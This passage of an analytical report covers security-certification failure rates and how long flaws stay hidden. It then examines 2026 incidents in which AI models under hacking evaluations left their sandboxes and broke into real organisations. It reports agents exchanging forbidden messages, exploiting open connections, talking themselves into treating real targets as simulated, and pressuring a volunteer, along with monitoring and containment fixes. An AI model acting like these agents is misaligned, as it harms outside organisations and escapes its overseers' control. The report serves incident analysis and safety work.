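The study may have missed many vulnerabilities, because its program found a product record for only 684 certificates, or 13% of the total. The study counts the other 87% as having no known vulnerability, although it had no way to look them up. Dividing the 362 vulnerable certificates by 684 instead gives 53%. That figure is probably too high, because a product is more likely to have a record if someone has reported a flaw in it. For products that outsiders study at all, the true share is probably between 7% and 53%.

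Janovsky and colleagues call their count a lower bound because many flaws never reach the database. That is fair for vulnerabilities, but the count could overstate the number of false assurances. They matched flaws to products without checking whether each flaw fell within the scope of the evaluation, so a flaw in an excluded part counts against the product. One network camera, for example, was certified on the assumption that attackers could not connect anything to its local network.

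About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product was certified, and the public documents often do not show whether the certified version had already fixed them. Some had not been fixed. One vendor issued an update three years after certification to repair three flaws that were public before the product was certified. The other 59% became public after certification, so they are better evidence that evaluators approved products with unreported flaws.

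### The missing smartcards

The study has almost no information on smartcards and security chips, which make up 32.8% of all certificates, according to the project's Common Criteria statistics from 2026. The database search found only two distinct flaws in them, ROCA and the Titan leak, which together affected 23 certificates. Janovsky and colleagues left smartcards out of most of their analysis because the smartcard industry does not use the database as its main channel for reporting flaws.

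Leaving smartcards out of the overall rate as well would raise it from about 7% to roughly 10%, if they were also about a third of certificates at the time of the study. The data don't support any failure rate for smartcards. Even the count of certificates affected by ROCA is incomplete. The program linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those 16. Some of the 119 had probably inherited the flaw.

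The project has kept collecting certificates, and its Common Criteria search page listed 6,995 records in September 2026. But its publication list, sec-certs' *Research*, includes no newer count of vulnerable products. The later papers are about how certified products depend on each other. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) identified about a dozen components that at least 10% of all certified products relied on.

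In March 2026, two members of the group, Matyáš and Švenda, presented newer figures for smartcards in *Insights from the world of certified computer security products and systems*. They reported that ten products, typically chips with cryptographic functions, were inside 16% of all active certified smartcards. They estimated that a flaw in the cryptography of such a widely used component would spread to about 70% of the products that depend on it. They said ROCA, which affected more than 50 certified products, was "not an outlier".

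Certified products therefore fail in groups. A government that buys identity cards from three suppliers to spread its risk may find the same chip in all of them. The government should worry most about such a shared failure, but the failure rate per certificate is a poor measure of its likelihood.

### Do higher grades mean fewer flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products with a higher Evaluation Assurance Level had fewer vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two rankings are unrelated.

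The correlation between the level and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation with their average severity was −0.28, so the flaws in products with higher levels tended to be less severe. The separate grade for resistance to attack had slightly stronger correlations, −0.08 with number and −0.34 with severity.

The study describes the correlations with severity as strong. That seems generous, since a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rankings. The correlation also doesn't show that stricter evaluation caused the difference. Products with higher levels may be simpler, or harder for outsiders to obtain and study. And because smartcards were missing, buyers can't use the result to judge whether an EAL6 chip is safer than an EAL4 one.

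The most common flaw was the buffer overflow, in which a program handles more data than it has reserved space for. It accounted for 892 of the 3,114 vulnerabilities. Certified products had much the same weaknesses as uncertified open-source software.

### How long the earlier flaws stayed hidden

The table below gives the latency of each earlier case with a usable starting date. Latency runs from the flaw's introduction if that date is known, and otherwise from a launch, publication or certification. The dates for TPM-Fail, Minerva and Titan come from certificates listed in sec-certs. For ROCA, the earliest known vulnerable devices date from 2007, according to Matyáš's *From ROCA (Fun & troubles with RSA keypairs) to improved security certification*.

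| Case | Start of the clock | Public | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First KVM-only escape | Flaw became exploitable, 2020 | 2021 | About 5 months to discovery |
| TPM-Fail | Chip certified, 2018 | 2019 | About 1 year |
| Diebold AccuVote-TS | Date of the code, 2002 | 2003 | Just over 1 year |
| Dominion ImageCast X | Adopted across Georgia, 2020 | 2022 | About 2 years |
| Foreshadow | SGX launched, 2015 | 2018 | About 3 years |
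| CacheWarp | AMD's paper on SEV-SNP, 2020 | 2023 | Almost 4 years |
| KVM flaw of November 2026 | Faulty fix, 2022 | 2026 | Almost 4 years |
| WireTap | SGX moved to mainstream servers, 2021 | 2025 | About 4 years |
| Zapscape | Flaw introduced, 2020 | 2026 | About 6 years |
| Taiwan's citizen cards | Card introduced, 2006–07 | 2013 | 6–7 years |
| ROCA | Earliest known vulnerable device, 2007 | 2017 | About 10 years |
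| Minerva | Chip's cryptographic software certified, 2009 | 2019 | About 10 years |
| SIKE | Underlying method proposed, 2011 | 2022 | About 11 years |
| Titan | Chip's cryptographic library certified, 2010 | 2021 | About 11 years |
| VENOM | Flaw introduced, 2004 | 2015 | About 11 years |
| KRACK | Security proofs published, 2005 | 2017 | About 12 years |
| EUCLEAK | Flaw introduced, about 2010 | 2024 | About 14 years |
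| OCB2 | Published with its proof, 2004 | 2018 | About 14 years |
| Januscape | Flaw introduced, 2010 | 2026 | Almost 16 years |

The median time to discovery is six or seven years. The table includes only flaws that somebody found, so it doesn't show that half of all flaws come to light within seven years. If a chip designer made two mistakes in 2022, and one takes three years to discover and the other fifteen, the first could be in the table today but the second could not appear until 2037. For recent products, the table can include only the flaws that were found quickly, which makes the typical time to discovery look shorter than it is.

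Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They include those patients in the estimate by recording how long each has survived so far. Security researchers could likewise follow every certified product from its certification date, including products that haven't been broken. The sec-certs data already contain those dates. It would be harder to record how much effort had gone into attacking each product.

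### Older studies of ordinary software

Several studies have measured how long flaws last in software generally, but they use different start or end points. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, reported in *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that vulnerabilities typically went undetected for about four years. It warned that its method probably overstated the time, because advisories often list every earlier version as affected without anyone having checked when the flaw was introduced.

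*Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) traced the lines changed by Android's security fixes back to when programmers first added them. A fix can change lines of different ages, so the study gives a minimum and a maximum lifetime for each flaw. The minimum averaged about 2.4 years and the maximum about 3.7. Some maximum lifetimes exceeded 6,000 days (about 16 years), longer than Android had existed, presumably because Android had taken in older code.

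*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of cryptographic libraries, measures how long a vulnerability lasts up to the point when the developer releases a patch. Users can remain exposed for longer because, as the paper notes, many keep running the old version.

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) examined zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developer, for which someone had already written a working attack. An anonymous research group, some of whose members had worked for governments, supplied the data for 2002 to 2016. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. A quarter of the flaws stayed secret for less than a year and a half and another quarter for more than nine and a half years, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Over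 half were still secret when the study appeared.

RAND measured from when somebody found each flaw, so the flaws had existed for longer than its figures show. A product could therefore have no publicly known flaws for years while a few people knew how to break it.

These figures come from one group's collection, and Ablon said in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a talk on the study, that they apply only to similar collections. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also points out that RAND measured how often secret flaws became public, whereas a government that keeps a flaw secret mainly needs to know whether a rival has found it too, which rivals don't announce.

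### What AI changed in 2026

All these studies describe flaws that people found, mostly by hand. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw, 11 years older than Januscape was, in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being unusually secure.

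By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The slow step was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. According to figures from Anthropic's disclosure page, quoted in Openwall (2026), the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97. Only 88 of the 1,596 had a public identifier in one of the standard databases. A study that counts flaws through such databases, as sec-certs does, would have missed most of them.

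Wider figures also show the increase. Google's count of newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026) in *Google*, a report for the news site The Record. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited.

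Exploitation has grown more slowly than discovery. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. It attributed the growth mainly to attackers exploiting high-risk flaws sooner, not to a surge in new zero-days. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) reports that attackers were known to have used only about 1% of the flaws AI had found. Many of these flaws had been public for only months, so that share may still grow.

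Early signs also suggest that different people are finding the same flaws more often. The security company VulnCheck identified 18 flaws found by Anthropic that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. RAND had found such overlaps to be rare. But 18 is a small share of Anthropic's thousands of findings, and its long queue of flaws to report partly explains the overlap.

AI-assisted searches will probably shorten the time that new flaws go unnoticed. Measured latencies may get longer in the short term, however, because the searches are also finding flaws that are decades old. The 6.8% from sec-certs probably understates the share of those products with known flaws today, because it predates these searches.

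### Systems that held

Some systems have withstood serious attempts to break them, and those attempts reveal more about security than a lack of reported failures does. In 2020 DARPA invited hackers to attack experimental processors designed to block common software attacks. DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours trying, roughly six and a half years of full-time work for one person. They found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. Four had been repaired by the end of the programme.

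Most critical flaws involved interactions between the hardware, its built-in software and the operating system. Most reports came from a harder version of the challenge, in which attackers could write their own vulnerable program and try to exploit it despite the processor's protections. If DARPA had allowed only its own test programs, the designs would have looked more secure than they were.

University of Michigan's *DARPA pitted 500 hackers against this computer chip. The chip won* (2021) announced that one design, Morpheus, went three months without a successful attack. This is evidence in its favour, but weaker than the headline suggests. DARPA gave only the total hours spent on all the designs, so the effort spent on Morpheus is unknown. The hackers worked remotely on emulated processors, which ruled out the physical attacks that broke many smartcards and enclaves. Morpheus was also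 one of several designs in the contest, so it may have survived partly by luck.

Until March 2026, the Xbox One was one of the best examples of a product that had lived up to its security assurances. Microsoft launched the games console in 2013, and its engineers called it "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced," according to TechSpot. Hackers broke other consoles of the period, but nobody publicly defeated the Xbox One's start-up protection for about 12 years. Then the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated full control of the original model.

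The Xbox One's design assumed that the processor would carry out its first instructions correctly, but Gaasedelen made it malfunction by disturbing its power supply. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes the program containing those instructions as small and heavily reviewed, with about 19 kilobytes of executable code. Closer review would not have helped, because the fault was in how the chip responded to the power disturbance. Microsoft cannot patch the program because it is permanently built into the chip.

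Finding the right settings for the attack took millions of trial runs, and even then only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeded. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* notes that the attack works only on the original console and is impractical for widespread use. The console was nearly obsolete by the time its protection failed, so the protection did most of what Microsoft needed. The same 12-year record would be less reassuring to someone who needs a secret kept for 30 years.

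The seL4 kernel still counts as a system that has held up, within the limits of its proofs. For any such system, a buyer should ask who tried to break it, for how long, and with what access. A test that finds no failures can put an upper limit on the chance of failure, but only against attackers like those who took part.

### Which rates can be stated

The public record can show how many products of a given kind had a known vulnerability by a given date, but not how many were secure, because a flaw is counted only after somebody finds and reports it. For example, by 2023, researchers had linked about 7% of Common Criteria certificates to at least one known vulnerability. The products covered by the other 93% may have had flaws that nobody had reported.

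We also can't calculate a yearly rate. Certificates normally last five years, but dividing 6.8% by five to get 1.4% a year would be misleading, because some of the archived products had been on the market for much longer than the active ones, and 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the certificate was issued.

Data on failures are weakest for the products with the strongest assurances. Smartcards, for example, have some of the highest certification grades but almost no usable failure data. Nobody can tell from public evidence what share of certified chips would leak a key to a laboratory as persistent as NinjaLab, because nobody has attacked a random sample of them that persistently. Even a random sample of 30 chips, each attacked for the same number of months, would give a better estimate of that share than the whole list of famous breaches.

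## What has been claimed about isolating AI models, and what happened?

When AI companies measure how well a new model can hack, they also test the security of their own sandboxes, mostly without meaning to. They give the model hacking exercises inside a sandbox, often many thousands of times, with some of the public version's safeguards turned off. Nobody has run a similar experiment on security chips by paying experts to spend months attacking a random sample. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that models in these hacking tests had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems.

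These cases bear on two different claims. An isolation claim is that a model in a particular test environment cannot reach anything outside it, and one escape disproves it. A risk judgment is an estimate of how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. A model can escape from a test without coming close to causing a catastrophe, so an escape alone does not refute a risk judgment. It does weaken the judgment if it was based partly on the model being unable to escape, or on somebody noticing if it did.

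### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its tests of hacking ability ran in a "highly isolated environment" with tightly limited network access. In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that models in this environment had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The public learned of this assurance and its failure on the same day, so we cannot measure how long after the public claim the failure came. People inside the company had been relying on the isolation before then. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox, and gives a timeline.

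| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one copy of a model leaves a message for other copies, although OpenAI had not allowed them to communicate |
| 26 May | A model reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after a related outage, then makes repairs and resumes testing |
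| 8 July | Models get back onto the internet |
| 11–12 July | Models break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The alert came 54 days after a model first reached the internet. OpenAI had seen warning signs during that time, but the people who led the response in early July did not realise that the models were exchanging messages, or what this meant for containment. They repaired the affected service and let the tests resume. The models were back on the internet by 8 July.

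Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, stopped it and told the public before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was behind them.

OpenAI invited outside researchers from the AI evaluator METR and Redwood Research to study how the models had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, each a separate run of a model, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant the environment to isolate these agents from one another and from the internet, and it failed to do either.

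The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The company reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI first said that the models wanted the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many could already produce the required answer, but believed the scoring system would also check whether they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack would not have improved their scores.

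OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier events in training and most of the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts, relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Their figures are good evidence of the scale of the main attack, but not of how much else happened between May and July.

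OpenAI's isolation claim was false under the conditions it was meant to cover. The sandbox was meant to hold models while they tried to hack things, so it had to withstand models that were good at hacking. The models exploited previously unknown flaws, which makes the failure easier to understand. But a sandbox for testing hacking has to allow for unknown flaws, because the models' task is to find them.

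### A connection left open at a testing partner

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different organisation and a different model:

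- **Claude Opus 4.7** got into one company's systems in four separate runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter more of that company's systems. Early in the run, the model's written reasoning noted that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, but it then talked itself into believing that the internet was simulated.
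- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

All six runs used an environment built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers. The environment had a live internet connection. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew this, and Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

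In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. These transcripts showed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

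The wider search makes it less likely that Anthropic has overlooked another large incident, but it still depended on Claude recognising misconduct by other Claude models. The figure of 141,006 counts runs in which Anthropic believed that a model could have reached the internet, whether or not the model tried to, and the search behind that figure was incomplete.

Other developers had also used Irregular's environment. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests, after mistaking the site for part of the exercise. Meta confirmed a similar case to Fortune (2026). According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), Meta disclosed the case on 5 August and the model was Muse Spark 1.1.

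Google's case became public last. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and that Irregular notified the affected developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. According to a running list of such cases by the software developer Willison (2026), Google had decided that the incidents did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped after identifying the companies as real.

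| Developer | Environment | Models | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own | Mainly an internal research model, also GPT-5.6 Sol | May to July 2026 | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Irregular's | Early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | January 2026, then from April | 30 July; January case on 9 September |
| OpenAI | Irregular's | Not named | Not stated | 4 August |
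| Meta | Irregular's | Muse Spark 1.1 | Not stated | 5 August |
| Google | Irregular's | Gemini | May 2026 | 18 September |

The failures in the last four rows all involved Irregular's environment, so they are not independent. Similarly, the same Infineon library put the same flaw into many countries' identity cards. A developer that hired Irregular for a second opinion got the same open connection as its competitors.

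Of the four ways an assurance can fail, "deployed differently" fits these cases best, because the developers believed the environment was sealed when it was open. That description may be too generous to the developers. A source told Sabin that they and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that Irregular's tests typically had internet access. If so, nobody had clearly promised that the environment was sealed, and the developers told their models it was without ever checking.

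The public list is probably incomplete. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service for distributing software, in May. Willison also lists cases in which a developer had deliberately given its models web access. Those cases raise questions about the models' behavior, but they don't involve failed isolation claims.

### Misconfiguration or growing capability?

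Irregular emphasised that the cases in its environment did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic took a similar view in July. Its models had used basic techniques over a connection that was already open, and it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models do not act as their developers intend. If this is right, the remedy is mostly better checking.

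OpenAI called its own case, the Hugging Face incident, a "warning shot". It wrote that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. It expected other developers' models, including openly available ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

Misconfiguration explains Irregular's cases much better than OpenAI's, where the models got through a barrier that the company had tested. Greater capability also matters in Irregular's cases, because an open connection is dangerous only if the model can do something with it. Anthropic began this kind of testing in February 2025 with 40 exercises and a much weaker model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which would probably have done far less damage with the same connection. We can't measure how much of the change is due to capability, because Anthropic has also added many more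 tests since then, and nobody has said when Irregular's connection was first open.

Anthropic moved away from a purely operational explanation. A month after the first disclosure, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as both a security failure and evidence of two alignment problems. The first was motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away signs that its targets are real. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also accepted some blame for the models' confusion, because it had told them they had no internet access. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

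The tests encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had unknowingly received an impossible task. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, 93% came from those 198. The models rarely gave up on an impossible task, as a person eventually would.

Anthropic tested a related explanation by training a model on 80 flawed exercises that models could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic ran several of its public models through the same simulations, and none misbehaved as badly. This is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it more likely to break out. The experiment does not show that cheating in training caused the real incidents, and Anthropic does not claim it was the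 only cause.

There are also some hopeful signs. Some of OpenAI's agents saw what the others were doing and refused to join in. Google's model stopped once it recognised that it had entered real companies' systems, and so did the newest model in Anthropic's first three incidents. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into those three incidents, because they involved different exercises and were not a controlled comparison.

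### What the companies changed

Both companies had left their strongest safeguards out of the tests. OpenAI used automated monitors to read the models' written reasoning during much of its training and internal use, but not during these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. In a separate test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls.

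OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use software tools during training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also separating its test systems further, so that one broken component should not let a model out. It locked away the research model behind most of the attack. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

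Anthropic paused its hacking tests and concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to probe or leave the sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. A search of its recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox, but several of models exploiting configuration mistakes. None of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

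Outside testers of Anthropic's unreleased models must now commit to several new practices when they run hacking tests with reduced safeguards:

- They confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.
- They ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins.
- They check that each exercise can be solved.
- They tell the model what it must not do, rather than telling it that something is impossible.
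- They monitor the runs as they happen and stop any that go out of bounds.

The first of these would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, and it takes little effort. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, which had already tested its sandbox. Having a model try to escape beforehand is a better test, but it has the same weakness as California's red-team tests of voting machines. A model that fails to escape in a few hundred attempts may succeed in later ones, and a more capable model may succeed right away. Live monitoring is therefore the most valuable of the changes, because it does not require anyone to find every flaw in advance. Stronger isolation still matters because it gives the monitors time to work. The experiment that Schneier reported suggests that an off-the-shelf virtual machine may not give them enough.

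### Judgments of overall risk

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first detailed judgment of the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report mainly covered Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It reached the same conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR reviewed both reports and agreed with their conclusions, though it had reservations about some of the arguments. METR's confidence in Opus 4.6 rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident.

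Weeks of wide use support METR's conclusion, because a model that often tried to do serious harm would probably have been caught. But some incidents go unnoticed for months. In January, before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, an early version broke into a real organisation's systems, and nobody at Anthropic or METR knew until August. This doesn't contradict METR's conclusion, since the model was unfinished, was running without the usual safeguards in a test that asked it to hack, and caused nothing close to a catastrophe. It does show that METR was relying on an absence of known incidents, which is weaker evidence than an absence of any incidents.

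Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 assessed the models that existed on 15 July rather than a single named model. It treated misalignment in high-stakes settings separately from automated research, in which AI does a growing share of AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

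The disagreement is about how close the models were to a dangerous level of ability, not how much harm they were likely to do in July. It matters most for the next models, because if METR is right, a low risk in July is less reassuring about the following year. The earlier "very low" verdicts were about sabotage and this "low" one is about automated research, so the change does not show that the risk had risen.

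The two METR reviews of the August report also deserve different weight. For the section on automated research, METR saw a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can find gaps in its argument but can't discover an incident that the company has missed.

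15 July was eight days before Anthropic began the search that uncovered the break-ins. The August report describes how Anthropic monitors the AI agents that write code inside the company, and that monitoring is a reasonable basis for confidence about those agents. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its work on containment and monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where all four of its known incidents happened.

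## How should a probability of containing AI be stated?

Labels like "low" and "very low" are hard to check afterwards, because a developer whose model escapes can say that "very low" never meant impossible, and a critic can attribute a lack of escapes to luck. A number helps only if the developer also states exactly what it is the probability of.

### What a usable claim names

If a developer says a model has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking out, that could mean in a single run or over a whole year. Anthropic's wider search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. If each of those runs had carried a one-in-a-million chance of a breakout, Anthropic should have expected about 480 breakouts.

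The US National Academies recommend that developers of critical software state explicitly which properties they claim for it and give prominence to their assumptions about its surroundings. For AI containment, a complete claim might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Any data from the model reaches a computer outside the test network |
| Period | January to March 2027 |
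| Number of runs | 20,000 |
| Model | One named version, with its safeguards against hacking turned off |
| Configuration | One version of the sandbox, with no internet connection and with live monitoring |
| Attacker | The model itself, trying to get out, with copies of it cooperating |
| Probability | At most 1% over all 20,000 runs |

The claim lapses if anyone changes the model or the sandbox.

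A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much these details matter. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst of these runs, the agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

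The overall rate of 8% describes none of the models well. Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox. Counting only escapes, the rate in the same test was 0 in 122.

### Calibration and the Brier score

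A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities they give. A single forecast can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If they give a sandbox a 1% chance of failing and it fails, they may have been wrong or just unlucky.

The Brier score measures accuracy over many forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

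Suppose a laboratory tests ten sandboxes and a model gets out of two of them.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1% for every sandbox | 0.196 |
| 20% for every sandbox | 0.160 |
| 70% for the two that failed, 10% for the other eight | 0.026 |

The forecaster who said 20% every time was perfectly calibrated but did not help the laboratory decide which sandbox to fix. The last forecaster scored much better because they could tell the weak sandboxes from the strong ones.

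The Brier score barely separates good forecasts from bad ones when an event is very rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 ends in a breach. A forecaster who said "1 in 1,000" for every run scores 0.000999, and one who said "1 in a million" scores 0.001000, even though the second understated the risk by a factor of 1,000. A logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so it separates the two much better, but only once a breach has happened.

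A developer can partly get around this by forecasting more frequent events. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) suggests checking an estimate of catastrophic risk against what it implies about smaller, more common disasters. An AI company could predict how often its models will find a configuration mistake, try a forbidden connection or slip past a monitor, and publish how accurate its predictions were. A team that is badly wrong about these events does not deserve trust when it puts the chance of a breach at one in a million. Good predictions support such an estimate less than bad ones undermine it, because a rare breach may have causes that the common events do not share.

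### Correcting for a flawed argument

When an expert calculates a tiny probability, it holds only if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Ord and colleagues therefore add a term for the possibility that it isn't:

P(breach) = P(breach | sound) × P(sound) + P(breach | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose a developer calculates that a sandbox has a one-in-a-million chance of letting a model out during a series of tests. Reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of a breach is 10%. The result is

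0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the developer's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the developer refined the design and calculated one in a billion instead, the total would still be about 1 in 1,000. To bring it down, someone has to check the argument, or add a protection that would still work if the argument were wrong.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an error can occur: the background theory, the model of the particular case, and the calculation. The cryptographic failures described earlier fit these quite well. SIKE relied on a false assumption about mathematics, KRACK exploited something the model left out, and OCB2's proof contained a mistake.

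Ord and colleagues use retracted papers as a rough guide to how likely a flaw is. They cite a study of biomedical journals which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. These figures are probably too low, because serious mistakes don't always lead to a retraction.

The paper's main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, but it also discusses a safety analysis for an earlier accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. In that analysis, physicists put the chance of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it was meant to bound. The argument did turn out to be flawed, because it treated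 Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Nobody noticed the flaw until the Brookhaven accelerator had been running for five years.

The corrected analysis still found a tiny risk, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. But extremely small figures deserve suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a talk in which a physicist mentioned accelerator risks below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is much larger than the estimate itself.

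For AI, a 1% chance that a developer's safety argument is flawed may be too low an estimate. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this. Anthropic's claim may still have been true, but METR has reviewed only a handful of such arguments, so finding even one inadequately supported suggests that the chance of a flaw is higher than 1%.

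Uncertainty can lower a moderate probability estimate, such as 30%, as well as raise it. This is a weak objection to the correction when the original estimate is one in a million, because almost any other value is higher.

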